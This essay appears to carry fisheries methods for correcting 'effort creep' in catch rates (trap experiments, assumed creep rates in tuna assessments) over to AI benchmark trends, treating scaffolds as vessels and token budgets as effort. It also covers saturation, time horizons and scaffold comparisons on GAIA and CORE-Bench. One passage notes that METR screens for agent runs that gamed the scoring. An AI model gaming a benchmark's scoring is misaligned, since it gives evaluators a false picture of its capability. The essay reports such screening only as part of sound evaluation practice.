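Estimated fishing power unexpectedly fell by about 40% between 1983 and 1991, and by 1997 it had recovered only part of the loss. Nobody in the fishery had reported a change that could explain the early fall, and the first boats in the fleet did not get twin trawls until 1988. Mahévas and colleagues suggest that either the index vessel was a poor choice or fishing power and the accessibility of the fish are not separable in the way the model assumes. If the index vessel had been getting better at catching anglerfish, its catch rates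 would have overstated the stock, and the fleet would have seemed to get worse. The method relied on a single vessel, and the study had no independent record of the stock that could settle the question.

Tuna fisheries rarely have surveys, so analysts sometimes compare one type of gear with another. Hoyle cites a study by Kolody that compared purse seiners with longliners in two Indian Ocean stock assessments. The purse seiners' fishing power grew faster than the longliners', by 1.25% a year in the yellowfin assessment and 4.1% a year in the bigeye assessment. Longliners have improved too, but the comparison can't measure by how much. Hoyle therefore adds an allowance for their improvement, without a separate baseline to measure it against.

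Close-kin mark-recapture may provide a better baseline. It estimates the number of adult fish from how often genetic samples contain close relatives, without relying on catch rates. But Hoyle expects it to take some time to build a long enough series of estimates.

### Testing old gear beside new gear

Researchers can also measure an improvement directly by fishing with old and new gear side by side. A study of Norway's coastal lobster fishery did this to correct a series of catch rates that began in 1928. An average of about 40 volunteer fishers a year had reported their catches, number of traps and fishing dates, but not the type of trap.

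The researchers filled the gap by asking fishers which traps they and their communities had used, and when. Four types had dominated in turn. Box-shaped wooden traps replaced cylindrical wooden ones in the 1950s. In the 1980s fishers increasingly used wooden traps with a second chamber, which makes it harder for lobsters to escape. Since about 2000 they have mostly used two-chamber traps made of steel and synthetic mesh.

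The team then obtained original traps of each type, restored them where necessary and fished with all four for 12 days in September 2014. They placed the traps at random points within chosen areas, inside and outside a lobster reserve, and left each one down for a night. The 326 hauls caught 157 lobsters. After adjusting for depth and for the reserve, the researchers estimated these average catches:

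| Trap | Lobsters per haul |
|---|---|
| Cylindrical, one chamber | 0.22 |
| Wooden box, one chamber | 0.28 |
| Wooden box, two chambers | 0.75 |
| Steel and mesh, two chambers | 0.88 |

The size of the stock did not affect the comparison because all four trap types fished the same grounds over the same days, and random placement kept any one type from getting all the best spots. The researchers used the results to weight each year's effort, so 100 modern traps count as much as 400 cylindrical ones. Finally, they fitted a model that allowed for differences between areas and for the fall in catches during each season.

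| Index | 1928 to 2019 | 1980 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised, without trap correction | −70% | +8% |
| Standardised, with trap correction | −92% | −57% |

The stock seems roughly stable since 1980 without the correction, but with it, more than half of the lobsters remaining then have gone. Standardisation alone did not help here, because the raw catch rates, which had fallen by 81% since 1928, were closer to the corrected index than the standardised but uncorrected index was.

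The correction is itself uncertain because it applies trap efficiencies from one site in 2014 to nine decades of fishing along the coast, and it assumes all fishers in a given year used the same mix of traps. The difference between one-chamber and two-chamber traps was statistically significant, but the difference between the two modern types was not. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different plausible trap mixes and efficiencies to measure some of this uncertainty.

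They also had no usable data on engines, GPS, echo-sounders or trap haulers, or on the fishery's move into deeper water, so they consider their estimate of creep conservative. This kind of experiment measures only the effects of gear that researchers think to test.

### How fast does fishing power grow?

Most fisheries have neither a usable survey nor an experiment, so analysts often borrow a rate from elsewhere. Hoyle cites a synthesis by Eigaard and colleagues (2014), who found an average increase of 3.2% a year across a range of studies. Most estimates in the review by Palomares and Pauly (2019) are similar, falling between 2% and 4% a year.

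Palomares and Pauly also found that longer studies give lower rates. Their fitted formula, with $T$ for the number of years a study covers, is

$$\text{creep rate (\% per year)} = 13.8 \times T^{-0.511}$$

The exponent is close to minus one half, so a study four times as long gives about half the rate.

| Years covered | Predicted rate per year | Fishing power at the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
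| 5 | 6.1% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.3% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

Analysts can go badly wrong by extending a short-term rate. If the five-year rate held for a century, fishing power would grow about 360-fold.

Palomares and Pauly think short studies overestimate creep because researchers tend to measure it just after an effective new technology has arrived. Advances like GPS do not come every five years, so on this view the lower long-term rates are more accurate.

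But Scherrer and Galbraith (2020) argue that long-term estimates are too low. Long studies tend to miss equipment that owners add to existing vessels and knowledge that crews build up. So the fall in the formula probably reflects both biases, and we cannot tell from the published rates how much each contributes. Hoyle accepts both arguments and treats the 1.3% for a century as a probable underestimate.

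The lobster traps provide a rough check on the formula. The corrected and uncorrected indices diverge by about 1.5% a year over 91 years, close to the 1.4% the formula predicts for a study of that length. But this check covers only traps, and most of the gain came from a single change, the second chamber.

Some changes reduce catchability. Old vessels break down more often, and in the early 1990s falling fish prices led owners of Japanese longliners to replace experienced crews with cheaper ones. Fish can also learn to avoid hooks, and fishing removes the boldest first, which leaves a population that is harder to catch. Hoyle suggests this may help explain why tuna catch rates fell so steeply in the 1950s, when catches were still small. If fishing eases, some of the lost catchability may return. An analyst who adds up the gains from new equipment will miss these changes.

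### Running the assessment under several rates

Since no method gives a reliable rate for most fleets, Hoyle recommends running each stock assessment under several assumed rates. For an index that starts in year $a$, the correction for $n$ years later is

$$I^{\text{adjusted}}_{a+n} = \frac{I_{a+n}}{(1+c)^n}$$

where $c$ is the assumed creep rate. The same arithmetic would work for an AI benchmark trend on a suitable scale.

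Hoyle justifies a constant rate with research on technological progress in general, which finds that performance tends to fluctuate around a steady exponential trend. Individual fisheries can depart from this trend for decades. Dutch herring fishing saw almost no innovation for more than 300 years because the law prevented it. A study that Eigaard cites found that pair trawlers in the Faroe Islands increased their daily saithe catches by 50% after the government switched from catch quotas to effort limits. Owners had replaced old vessels with modern ones of the same nominal capacity.

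The rates Hoyle proposes for tropical longline indices depend on whether the regression includes vessel effects. Analysts would add 0.5% a year in one scenario and 1.5% in another to an index that includes them. An index without vessel effects needs a further 0.5% to 1.5% for vessel turnover, for a total of 1% to 3%. For purse seiners fishing around floating objects, the proposed scenarios range from 1.5% to 4.85%.

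These ranges are wide enough to change the conclusion. If a longline index without vessel effects were flat from 1979 to 2023, density would have fallen to 65% of its starting level with creep of 1% a year, and to 27% with creep of 3%. The 2022 assessment of Indian Ocean bigeye tuna put the stock at 27% of its unfished level without creep and 17% with creep of 1% a year.

Hoyle would leave a rate of zero out of the usual scenarios, writing that "0% is rarely plausible". This seems right for modern industrial fleets, since zero is as much an assumption as any other rate and has less evidence behind it. But the upper end of the range is a matter of judgement on which scientists can disagree in good faith.

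The assessment model may not settle the matter either. A high creep rate can make the model's results implausible, but Hoyle warns that the cause may be something else, such as how the model treats fish movement or the number of young fish.

Tuna commissions, the international bodies that manage tuna fisheries, had only partly adopted the practice by mid-2024. The commission for southern bluefin tuna had assumed 0.5% a year since at least 2005. The 2024 assessment of bigeye in the eastern Pacific used 0%, 1% and 2%. Most other assessments left longline creep out of the models behind their management advice, or included it only in a side test. For Indian Ocean skipjack, scientists could not agree in 2020 on whether the purse seine index needed a correction, and the assessment included both 0% and 1.25%. Hoyle adds that accounting for creep makes stocks look more depleted, and that awareness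 of this is a barrier to including it.

Scientists from the five tuna commissions scheduled their first joint workshop on longline catch rates for October 2026 in Yokohama. *Project 122A* (Hamer, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plans, which include a session on effort creep and on how the Japanese, Taiwanese, Chinese and Korean fleets have changed. Its aims include developing a common framework for representing uncertainty about creep in stock assessments and recommending that the commissions keep systematic records of changes in fishing practice. The draft agenda cites a series of reports on Japanese longlining in the eastern Pacific as a model and describes public records of this kind as rare.

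## What in AI evaluation corresponds to the stock, the effort and the gear?

To apply these methods to benchmark scores, analysts need a counterpart in AI evaluation for each term in the catch equation. The table gives the closest matches and the main way each match fails to fit.

| Fisheries | AI evaluation | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | Tasks solved | A benchmark has a fixed number of tasks |
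| Year | Model | Many models are available at once |
| Vessel | Scaffold | Developers can train a model for one scaffold |
| Effort | Attempts, tokens or dollars | Doubling the effort does not double the tasks solved |
| Catchability | How well elicitation turns capability into solved tasks | Only comparisons between scaffolds have a meaning |
| Abundance | Underlying capability | Capability has no natural unit, and people disagree about where it ends and elicitation begins |

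The model takes the place of the year because all the scaffolds that run one model share the same weights, just as all the vessels fishing in one year share the same stock. Release dates put the models in order. Evaluators have the advantage that they can run an old model in a new scaffold for as long as the developer keeps the model available, whereas fisheries scientists cannot test a modern trawler on the 1980 stock.

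### Catch, vessel and catchability

A benchmark score corresponds to a catch rate, the number of tasks solved per attempt. Solving a task doesn't reduce a model's ability the way fishing reduces a stock, so evaluators can repeat a test as often as their budget allows. They do have to check that the tasks counted as solved were solved legitimately. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR looks for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring, using automatic flags and then several human reviewers. A stricter or laxer check would change the score.

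A benchmark has a fixed number of tasks, which limits the catch, meaning the number of tasks a model can solve. A longline's catch is also limited, by its 3,000 to 4,000 hooks, but Hoyle notes that researchers do not think full hooks matter much for tuna catch rates. At 20 fish per thousand hooks, 98% of the hooks are still free, whereas a model that solves 90% of a benchmark has only 10% of the tasks left.

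The scaffold is a good match for the vessel because both are bundles of equipment that an analyst usually has to treat as one thing. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied scaffolds in 2026 using a public leaderboard of agents, but their data were too coarse to separate the contributions of prompts, tools and other parts. A scaffold can also change while keeping its name, as a boat does when its owner fits a new sonar, so analysts would need to record the version.

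Catchability is harder to translate. In a fishery, $q$ is a share of the stock, but there is no total amount of capability for a scaffold to take a share of. Fishing power is easier to translate because it only compares one vessel with another, which is all standardisation needs. This comparison assumes that a good vessel has the same proportional advantage whether fish are plentiful or scarce. The equivalent assumption, that a good scaffold helps every model equally, is doubtful because Gundlach and colleagues found scaffolds that improved some models and hindered others.

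### Attempts, tokens and dollars

A crew that deploys its gear more often each day shows creep if scientists measure effort in days, but not if they count deployments. AI evaluators usually count attempts, and one attempt can contain almost any amount of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed agents up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one version of the test, the agent was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. Repeated submission raised performance on all five benchmarks where they studied it. Anyone who counted only attempts would record the same effort for an agent that submitted one answer as for an agent that submitted fifty.

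The next table shows how the choice of unit decides what counts as creep when the model itself stays the same.

| Change in the evaluation | Effort in attempts | Effort in tokens | Effort in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator raises the token limit | Creep | More effort | More effort |
| The scaffold makes five tries and submits the best | Creep | More effort | More effort |
| The provider halves the price per token | No change | No change | Creep |
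| A better prompt saves the agent wasted steps | Creep | Creep | Creep |

The second row also shows that gear and effort are not sharply distinct. Gundlach and colleagues count choosing the best of several tries as part of the scaffold, although its main effect is to use more tokens.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with Irregular, an AI security company, to test how larger budgets affect agents' performance on cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

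Analysts can't correct for differences in token budget by dividing the score by the number of tokens. The catch equation assumes that catch is proportional to effort, but AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. With the larger budget, the same model's score per attempt would be six times higher, but its score per million tokens would fall from 2.5 percentage points to 0.6.

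Measuring effort in dollars has the same problem and some others. Irregular proposed cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is the inverse of a catch rate per dollar. As the budget grows, cost per success starts high because agents with tiny budgets rarely succeed, then falls, and eventually rises again as the extra money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. So the catch rate per dollar changes with the budget, even for one model in one scaffold.

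According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of reaching a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. Some of that drop comes from cheaper computing and some from better models, so an index of tasks solved per dollar would combine the two effects.

The practical solution is to compare models at the same budget or publish the whole curve of score against spending. METR (2026) suggests that a single score is fine when extra spending barely changes it. When the score keeps rising with spending, the measure has to account for that. METR has often reported the score at which extra tokens stop helping, but some curves never level off at budgets evaluators can afford.

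Even with a fixed token budget, the measured speed of progress depends on the budget's size. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated time horizons on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks at different token limits, using an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. At the frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports corresponding doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

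AISI applied the same limit to every model in each series, so this difference is not effort creep. Newer models got more out of the extra tokens, partly because long tasks need more of them. Across cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, much as a shallow longline misses the fish that live deeper. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed it without a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

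An evaluator who used the low limit for older models and the high limit for newer ones would introduce creep. The rise from 2 hours to 14 is a factor of 7, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the low limit doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, the change of limit alone would look like 13 months of progress.

AISI has results of this kind mainly for cybersecurity and software. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model reached its plateau within the usual budget. In its March study, AISI also could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold, which has to summarise earlier work so that the agent can continue once the text is longer than the model can read at once.

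Tokens seem the best available unit of effort for separating the effect of the model from the effect of elicitation. Counting tokens captures increases in the budget per attempt, which counting attempts misses, and price cuts don't affect the count. Tokens are still an imperfect unit, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. Dollars are a better unit for someone deciding whether to buy the service.

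### Does post-training belong to the model or to elicitation?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text from a large collection of documents. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and work through problems. Both stages change the weights, so under the definition used here both add to underlying capability. But post-training also makes it easier to use what the model learned earlier, which sounds more like elicitation.

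In a 2024 study, METR measured the gains from post-training and scaffolding on the same scale. It tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and estimation. With a simple scaffold, the pretrained model solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version solved 30%. METR then gave the June 2023 version better tools and prompts, and added a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

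How much of the total 33-percentage-point rise came from elicitation depends on whether post-training counts as part of capability. If it does, elicitation supplied 8 points, or about a quarter. If capability means only what pretraining produced, the same measurements put elicitation's contribution at all 33 points.

There is some reason to prefer the narrower definition of capability. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model and thought that more effort would probably have raised its score. To the extent that it would have, the 5% reflects the model's difficulty working in the scaffold rather than a lack of knowledge. In a fishery, this corresponds to fish that are present but not biting.

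Other early work also grouped post-training with scaffolding. Davidson and colleagues (2023) studied "post-training enhancements", a category that includes scaffolds, and expressed each gain as the increase in pretraining compute that would have produced the same improvement. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary, some techniques improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute would have, and one agent scaffold was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase. This common unit is useful for forecasters, but it does not determine which gains belong to the model.

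The case for counting post-training as capability is that its effects stay in the weights, so they remain when a user changes scaffolds or someone steals the model. Counting it this way is also practical, because outsiders can usually tell when a developer has released a new version but have no way to divide its improvement between pretraining and post-training.

The rule still leaves awkward cases. METR's best scaffold included a second model, a copy of the model under test that METR had trained further on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. This copy had new weights, but it served as gear. Since the weights of the model under test had not changed, the gain counts as elicitation here.

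Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, are a more important example. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and reasoning tokens within the same few months. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and one effect is that the model uses more tokens. Under the rule above, the training adds to capability and the longer answers add to effort, so a score from a run with no token limit reflects both. A shared token limit caps the number of tokens each model can use, but it does not separate reasoning skill from the tendency to use more tokens.

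### Training a model inside its own scaffold

The boundary is even less clear when a developer trains the model in the scaffold that customers will use. The model can learn the scaffold's commands, its format for editing files and how it shortens long conversations, much as if a hatchery bred fish to take one fleet's bait. The developer can then adjust the scaffold to suit the new model.

Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could be doing this with its Claude models and Claude Code, which could explain the unusually high scores they observed for that combination on CORE-Bench. They cannot test this explanation with their data.

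Suppose a developer's old model solves 50% of the tasks in both an independent scaffold and the developer's own. The new model, trained inside the developer's scaffold, solves 70% there and 55% in the independent one. Measured capability growth is 5 points if the independent scaffold is the fixed method and 20 points if the developer's scaffold is. The extra 15 points are a pair effect, meaning they come from the combination of model and scaffold rather than from either alone.

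An independent scaffold leaves out an improvement that most of the developer's customers will receive, but the developer's own scaffold makes that improvement look more general than it is. For ambiguous variables such as sea temperature, Hoyle and colleagues advise calculating the index both ways, which seems sensible for models with a home scaffold too.

### Does a model have a capability of its own?

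Some researchers would object to separating a model's capability from its elicitation. A model needs a scaffold to do anything on an agentic benchmark, so perhaps only the combined system has a capability. Gundlach and colleagues come close to this view when they write that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which scaffold someone is running as which model. They also found that changing the scaffold reorders many leaderboards. If model A beats model B in one scaffold and loses to it in another, there is no simple answer to which is more capable.

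People also use whole systems rather than model weights alone. A company choosing a coding agent wants to know how well the product performs, and a security agency wants to know what an attacker could do with everything available. Dividing the score between model and scaffold may add little for them. As agents become networks of several models that call one another, it may also become harder to attribute the score to any one model.

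But a quantity can depend on the measuring method and still be useful. A fisheries index is defined relative to a standard vessel, and scientists can still use it to tell whether a stock has halved. McFadyen and colleagues similarly ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI in one scaffold, with the same prompts and token budgets. If the newest models do better under those conditions, the gain cannot come from improvements to the scaffold.

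Some decisions also depend on the weights separately. METR undertook its 2024 study because a model tested today may get a better scaffold next year, and its example protocol adds a safety margin for that possibility. The size of the margin depends on how much elicitation can add to fixed weights, a question that makes no sense if only complete systems have capabilities.

The disagreement therefore depends on how consistently models compare across scaffolds. If the new model beats the old one by a similar amount in every reasonable scaffold, a forecaster can treat the gain as a property of the weights. A single figure for the model would be misleading if the gain appears in one scaffold but not in another. Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings were largely the same across scaffolds on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, but changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks.

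Even with a consistent gain, capability differs from abundance. A fish stock contains some number of fish, which methods such as close-kin mark-recapture can estimate, but nobody has an equivalent count for capability. Capability also has more than one dimension. AISI found that newer models improved overall but did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. Similarly, a fish stock can grow in most areas and shrink in a few, and a single yearly index would not show the difference.

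### When the score stops following capability

Under hyperstability, the catch rate is $\text{CPUE} = \alpha N^{\beta}$, where $N$ is abundance and $\beta$ is below 1, so a 1% fall in the stock lowers the catch rate by only about $\beta$%. If scientists know $\beta$, they can calculate the change in the stock from the change in the catch rate. With $\beta = 0.5$, if the catch rate falls to 70% of its old level, the stock has fallen to $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of its old level.

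Benchmark scores, like catch rates under hyperstability, can change less than the thing they measure. Once a model solves nearly every task, further improvement can hardly raise its score. This problem, called saturation, hides growth, whereas hyperstability usually hides a decline.

The connection is fairly exact if a model's odds of success are proportional to its capability. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Let $p$ be the score and let $N$ now stand for capability, so that $p/(1-p)$ is proportional to $N$. A 1% increase in $N$ then raises the score by about $(1-p)$% of its current value. So $\beta$ equals $1-p$ and is no longer constant. It is 0.5 when the model solves half the tasks and 0.1 when it solves 90% of them.

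This affects scaffolds as well as models. A common remedy is the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a better scaffold adds 0.8 logits, which multiplies the odds of success by $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$. Its effect in percentage points depends on the model's success rate with the old scaffold.

| Score in the old scaffold | Score in the better scaffold | Gain in points |
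|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 50% | 69% | 19 |
| 70% | 84% | 14 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 |

The scaffold has the same effect throughout on the logit scale, but it adds about 19 percentage points at 50% and about 5 at 90%. An analyst working in percentages might wrongly conclude that scaffolds were becoming less important as models improved, or that strong models could not use them well.

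In the 2024 METR study, scaffolding supplied about a quarter of the total gain in percentage points but only about a seventh in logits. Scaffolding raised the score from 30% to 38%, which multiplied the odds much less than the rise from 5% to 30% did. How much elicitation contributed therefore depends on the scale, even when everyone agrees on where capability ends and elicitation begins.

The logit of a score works roughly like the logarithm of a catch rate, since both turn multiplication into addition. We can learn only from data whether real scaffolds add the same number of logits to weak and strong models. The logit is undefined when the score is 0% or 100%, just as the logarithm is undefined when the catch is zero.

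AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports such scores from tests on the institute's hardest simulated network attack so far. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The Astra models are clearly better at this task, but the success rates cannot show how much better, or which of the two is stronger.

When scores are near the ceiling, evaluators can make the test harder by limiting effort. The 2026 METR note quotes AISI's explanation that, without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons. A low limit makes models easier to tell apart but understates what they can do, so evaluators may have to choose between comparing models and measuring their full capability.

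### The time horizon as a scale

The time horizon avoids a fixed ceiling by using the length of tasks instead of the share solved. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on expert estimates. It then runs the AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

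$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing it, and $k$ is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when $t = h$, so $h$ is the time horizon.

On this scale, a constant gain in logits multiplies the horizon by a constant factor. If the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long, then $k = 1$, and the scaffold that adds 0.8 logits multiplies the horizon by 2.2. It would raise one model's horizon from 1 hour to 2.2 hours and another's from 10 hours to 22. The gain no longer shrinks as the model improves, as long as the test contains long enough tasks.

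That condition has been difficult to meet. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment and colleagues described the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Estimates were imprecise even before models reached that limit. For example, according to a METR note on the limitations of its time-horizon work, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

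A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time-horizon series would therefore appear to speed up as it passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, even if the models were improving steadily.

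The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for failed human attempts and for differences between people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. This is reassuring, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate, just as a constant $q$ cancels from a comparison of catch rates. The error from improving elicitation grows with time, so it does affect the growth rate.

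METR's method does not remove that error. For each new model, METR chooses a suitable scaffold, such as Claude Code or a simpler one of its own, and makes adjustments on a small set of practice tasks. This is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but in a fishery it would be like measuring the stock each year with whichever boat seemed best suited to that year's fish.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

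The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by combining benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that any one benchmark tends to become too easy within one to three years. But new models are usually tested on some of the same benchmarks as older ones, and this overlap links the newer models to the older ones.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model $m$ should obtain on benchmark $b$:

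$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, $a_b$, determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, without release dates or training compute. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

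Scores near 0% or 100% give little information about how capable a model is, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A saturated benchmark can stay in the data because harder ones separate the newer models.

The formula makes it possible to calculate what better elicitation does to the index. In logits, the expected score is $a_b(C_m - D_b)$. A gain of 0.8 logits on one benchmark is therefore equivalent to $0.8/a_b$ index points. Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, so the same gain is worth 10 points on the first and about 4 on the second. Ten points is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. (A model's overall index would move less if its other scores stayed the same.)

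The size of an index point also depends on the formula. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The objection is fair, and it applies to logits too. It weakens comparisons of models near the same level less than it weakens claims that progress has sped up or slowed down over many years, because those claims require a point to mean the same thing throughout.

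$C_m$ corresponds to the year effect in the fisheries regression, and $D_b$ resembles the effect of a fishing area. Ho and colleagues have no term that corresponds to the vessel. An analyst could add one for the scaffold, but would need results for the same models in more than one scaffold to estimate it separately from $C_m$.

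## How much does the scaffold change the score of one model?

The AI equivalent of comparing vessels within one year is to run one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks, as several groups did in 2026. The scaffold changed a model's score by a few percentage points in some studies and by 44 points in one.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps to answer them. Starace ran five models on the first two of its three difficulty levels, 139 questions in all, with three attempts at each question. Every model worked in three scaffolds:

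- ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action.
- Planner-actor-rater gives the same model three roles: making a plan, carrying it out and checking the answer.
- Planner-executor has the model write a full plan first and then carry it out.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, leaving out runs that one technical fault ended early.

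| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Opus, 26 for Haiku and only 6 for GPT-5.5. Chance alone will produce some gap, because the best score minus the worst can't be negative. For GPT-5.5, no difference between any two scaffolds was statistically significant.

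Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Anthropic's models fitted this prediction at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at Level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all five models. It also had the largest gap in logits (about 1.4, against 1.2 for Haiku), so the result doesn't depend on using percentages. The levels may differ because Opus scored above 80% in every scaffold at Level 1, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise its score.

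The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that kept its state between actions, while the two planning scaffolds both had a web search tool and a text editor. Between the planning scaffolds, Opus's scores differed by 1 point and Haiku's by 26. So the tools may account for most of Opus's gap between ReAct and the planning scaffolds. For Haiku, the way the scaffold organised the work mattered a great deal even with the same tools.

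Missing runs add to the uncertainty. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 did not finish, which left gaps in 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level, all involving Anthropic models. Most of the failures came from an error in Anthropic's web-fetching tool that affected only the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers, instead of leaving them out, halves Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. The error occurred after the software had dropped earlier tool calls from the model's context, which happens in long runs, so it may have affected the harder questions more often. If so, the true gap probably lies between the two figures.

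### General and specialised scaffolds

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers more benchmarks and reports both accuracy and cost. For most benchmarks, it has results from both a specialist scaffold and its own generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models.

In the most extreme cases, reaching a given accuracy cost about 100 times as much with the generalist scaffold as with the specialist one. By their estimate that prices fall about tenfold a year, this gap equals roughly two years of progress. The 100-fold figure compares the cheapest way to reach that accuracy in each scaffold, so the two results may come from different models.

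On GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist research scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate, but made others less accurate, more expensive or both. A pair of models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order after the switch, compared with 50% if the order were random. On ScienceAgentBench, by contrast, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate.

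Gundlach and colleagues also estimated whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores. They began with a regression that includes neither:

$$\text{logit}(\text{score}) = \mu + \beta \ln(\text{cost}) + B_b + \varepsilon$$

Here $B_b$ is the effect of benchmark $b$. This regression had an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519, so cost and benchmark explained about half the variation, after a penalty for the number of terms. In separate refits, adding a term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding a term for each model.

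This does not mean that scaffolds matter more than models in general. Many of the comparisons are with one generalist scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that specialist scaffolds would have a much larger advantage over a baseline without tools. The regression also favours scaffolds because most specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so it can fit each one's advantage there separately, while each model gets a single term for all the benchmarks. Holding cost constant also removes part of the advantage of stronger models, which tend to be more expensive.

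To estimate effort creep, we need to know whether scaffolds have been getting better. Gundlach and colleagues say their data cover too short a period to tell.

The 44-point difference comes from CORE-Bench. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* gives these scores on a corrected version with 39 tasks:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |
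| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |

GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's specialist scaffold, and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting. Yet CORE-Agent was the best of the three scaffolds for Opus 4.6.

The scaffold also changes the apparent progress from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 solved seven more tasks than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, one more in Claude Code and no more in OpenCode. These comparisons are rough, because each score comes from a single run and the two models did not always have the same reasoning settings.

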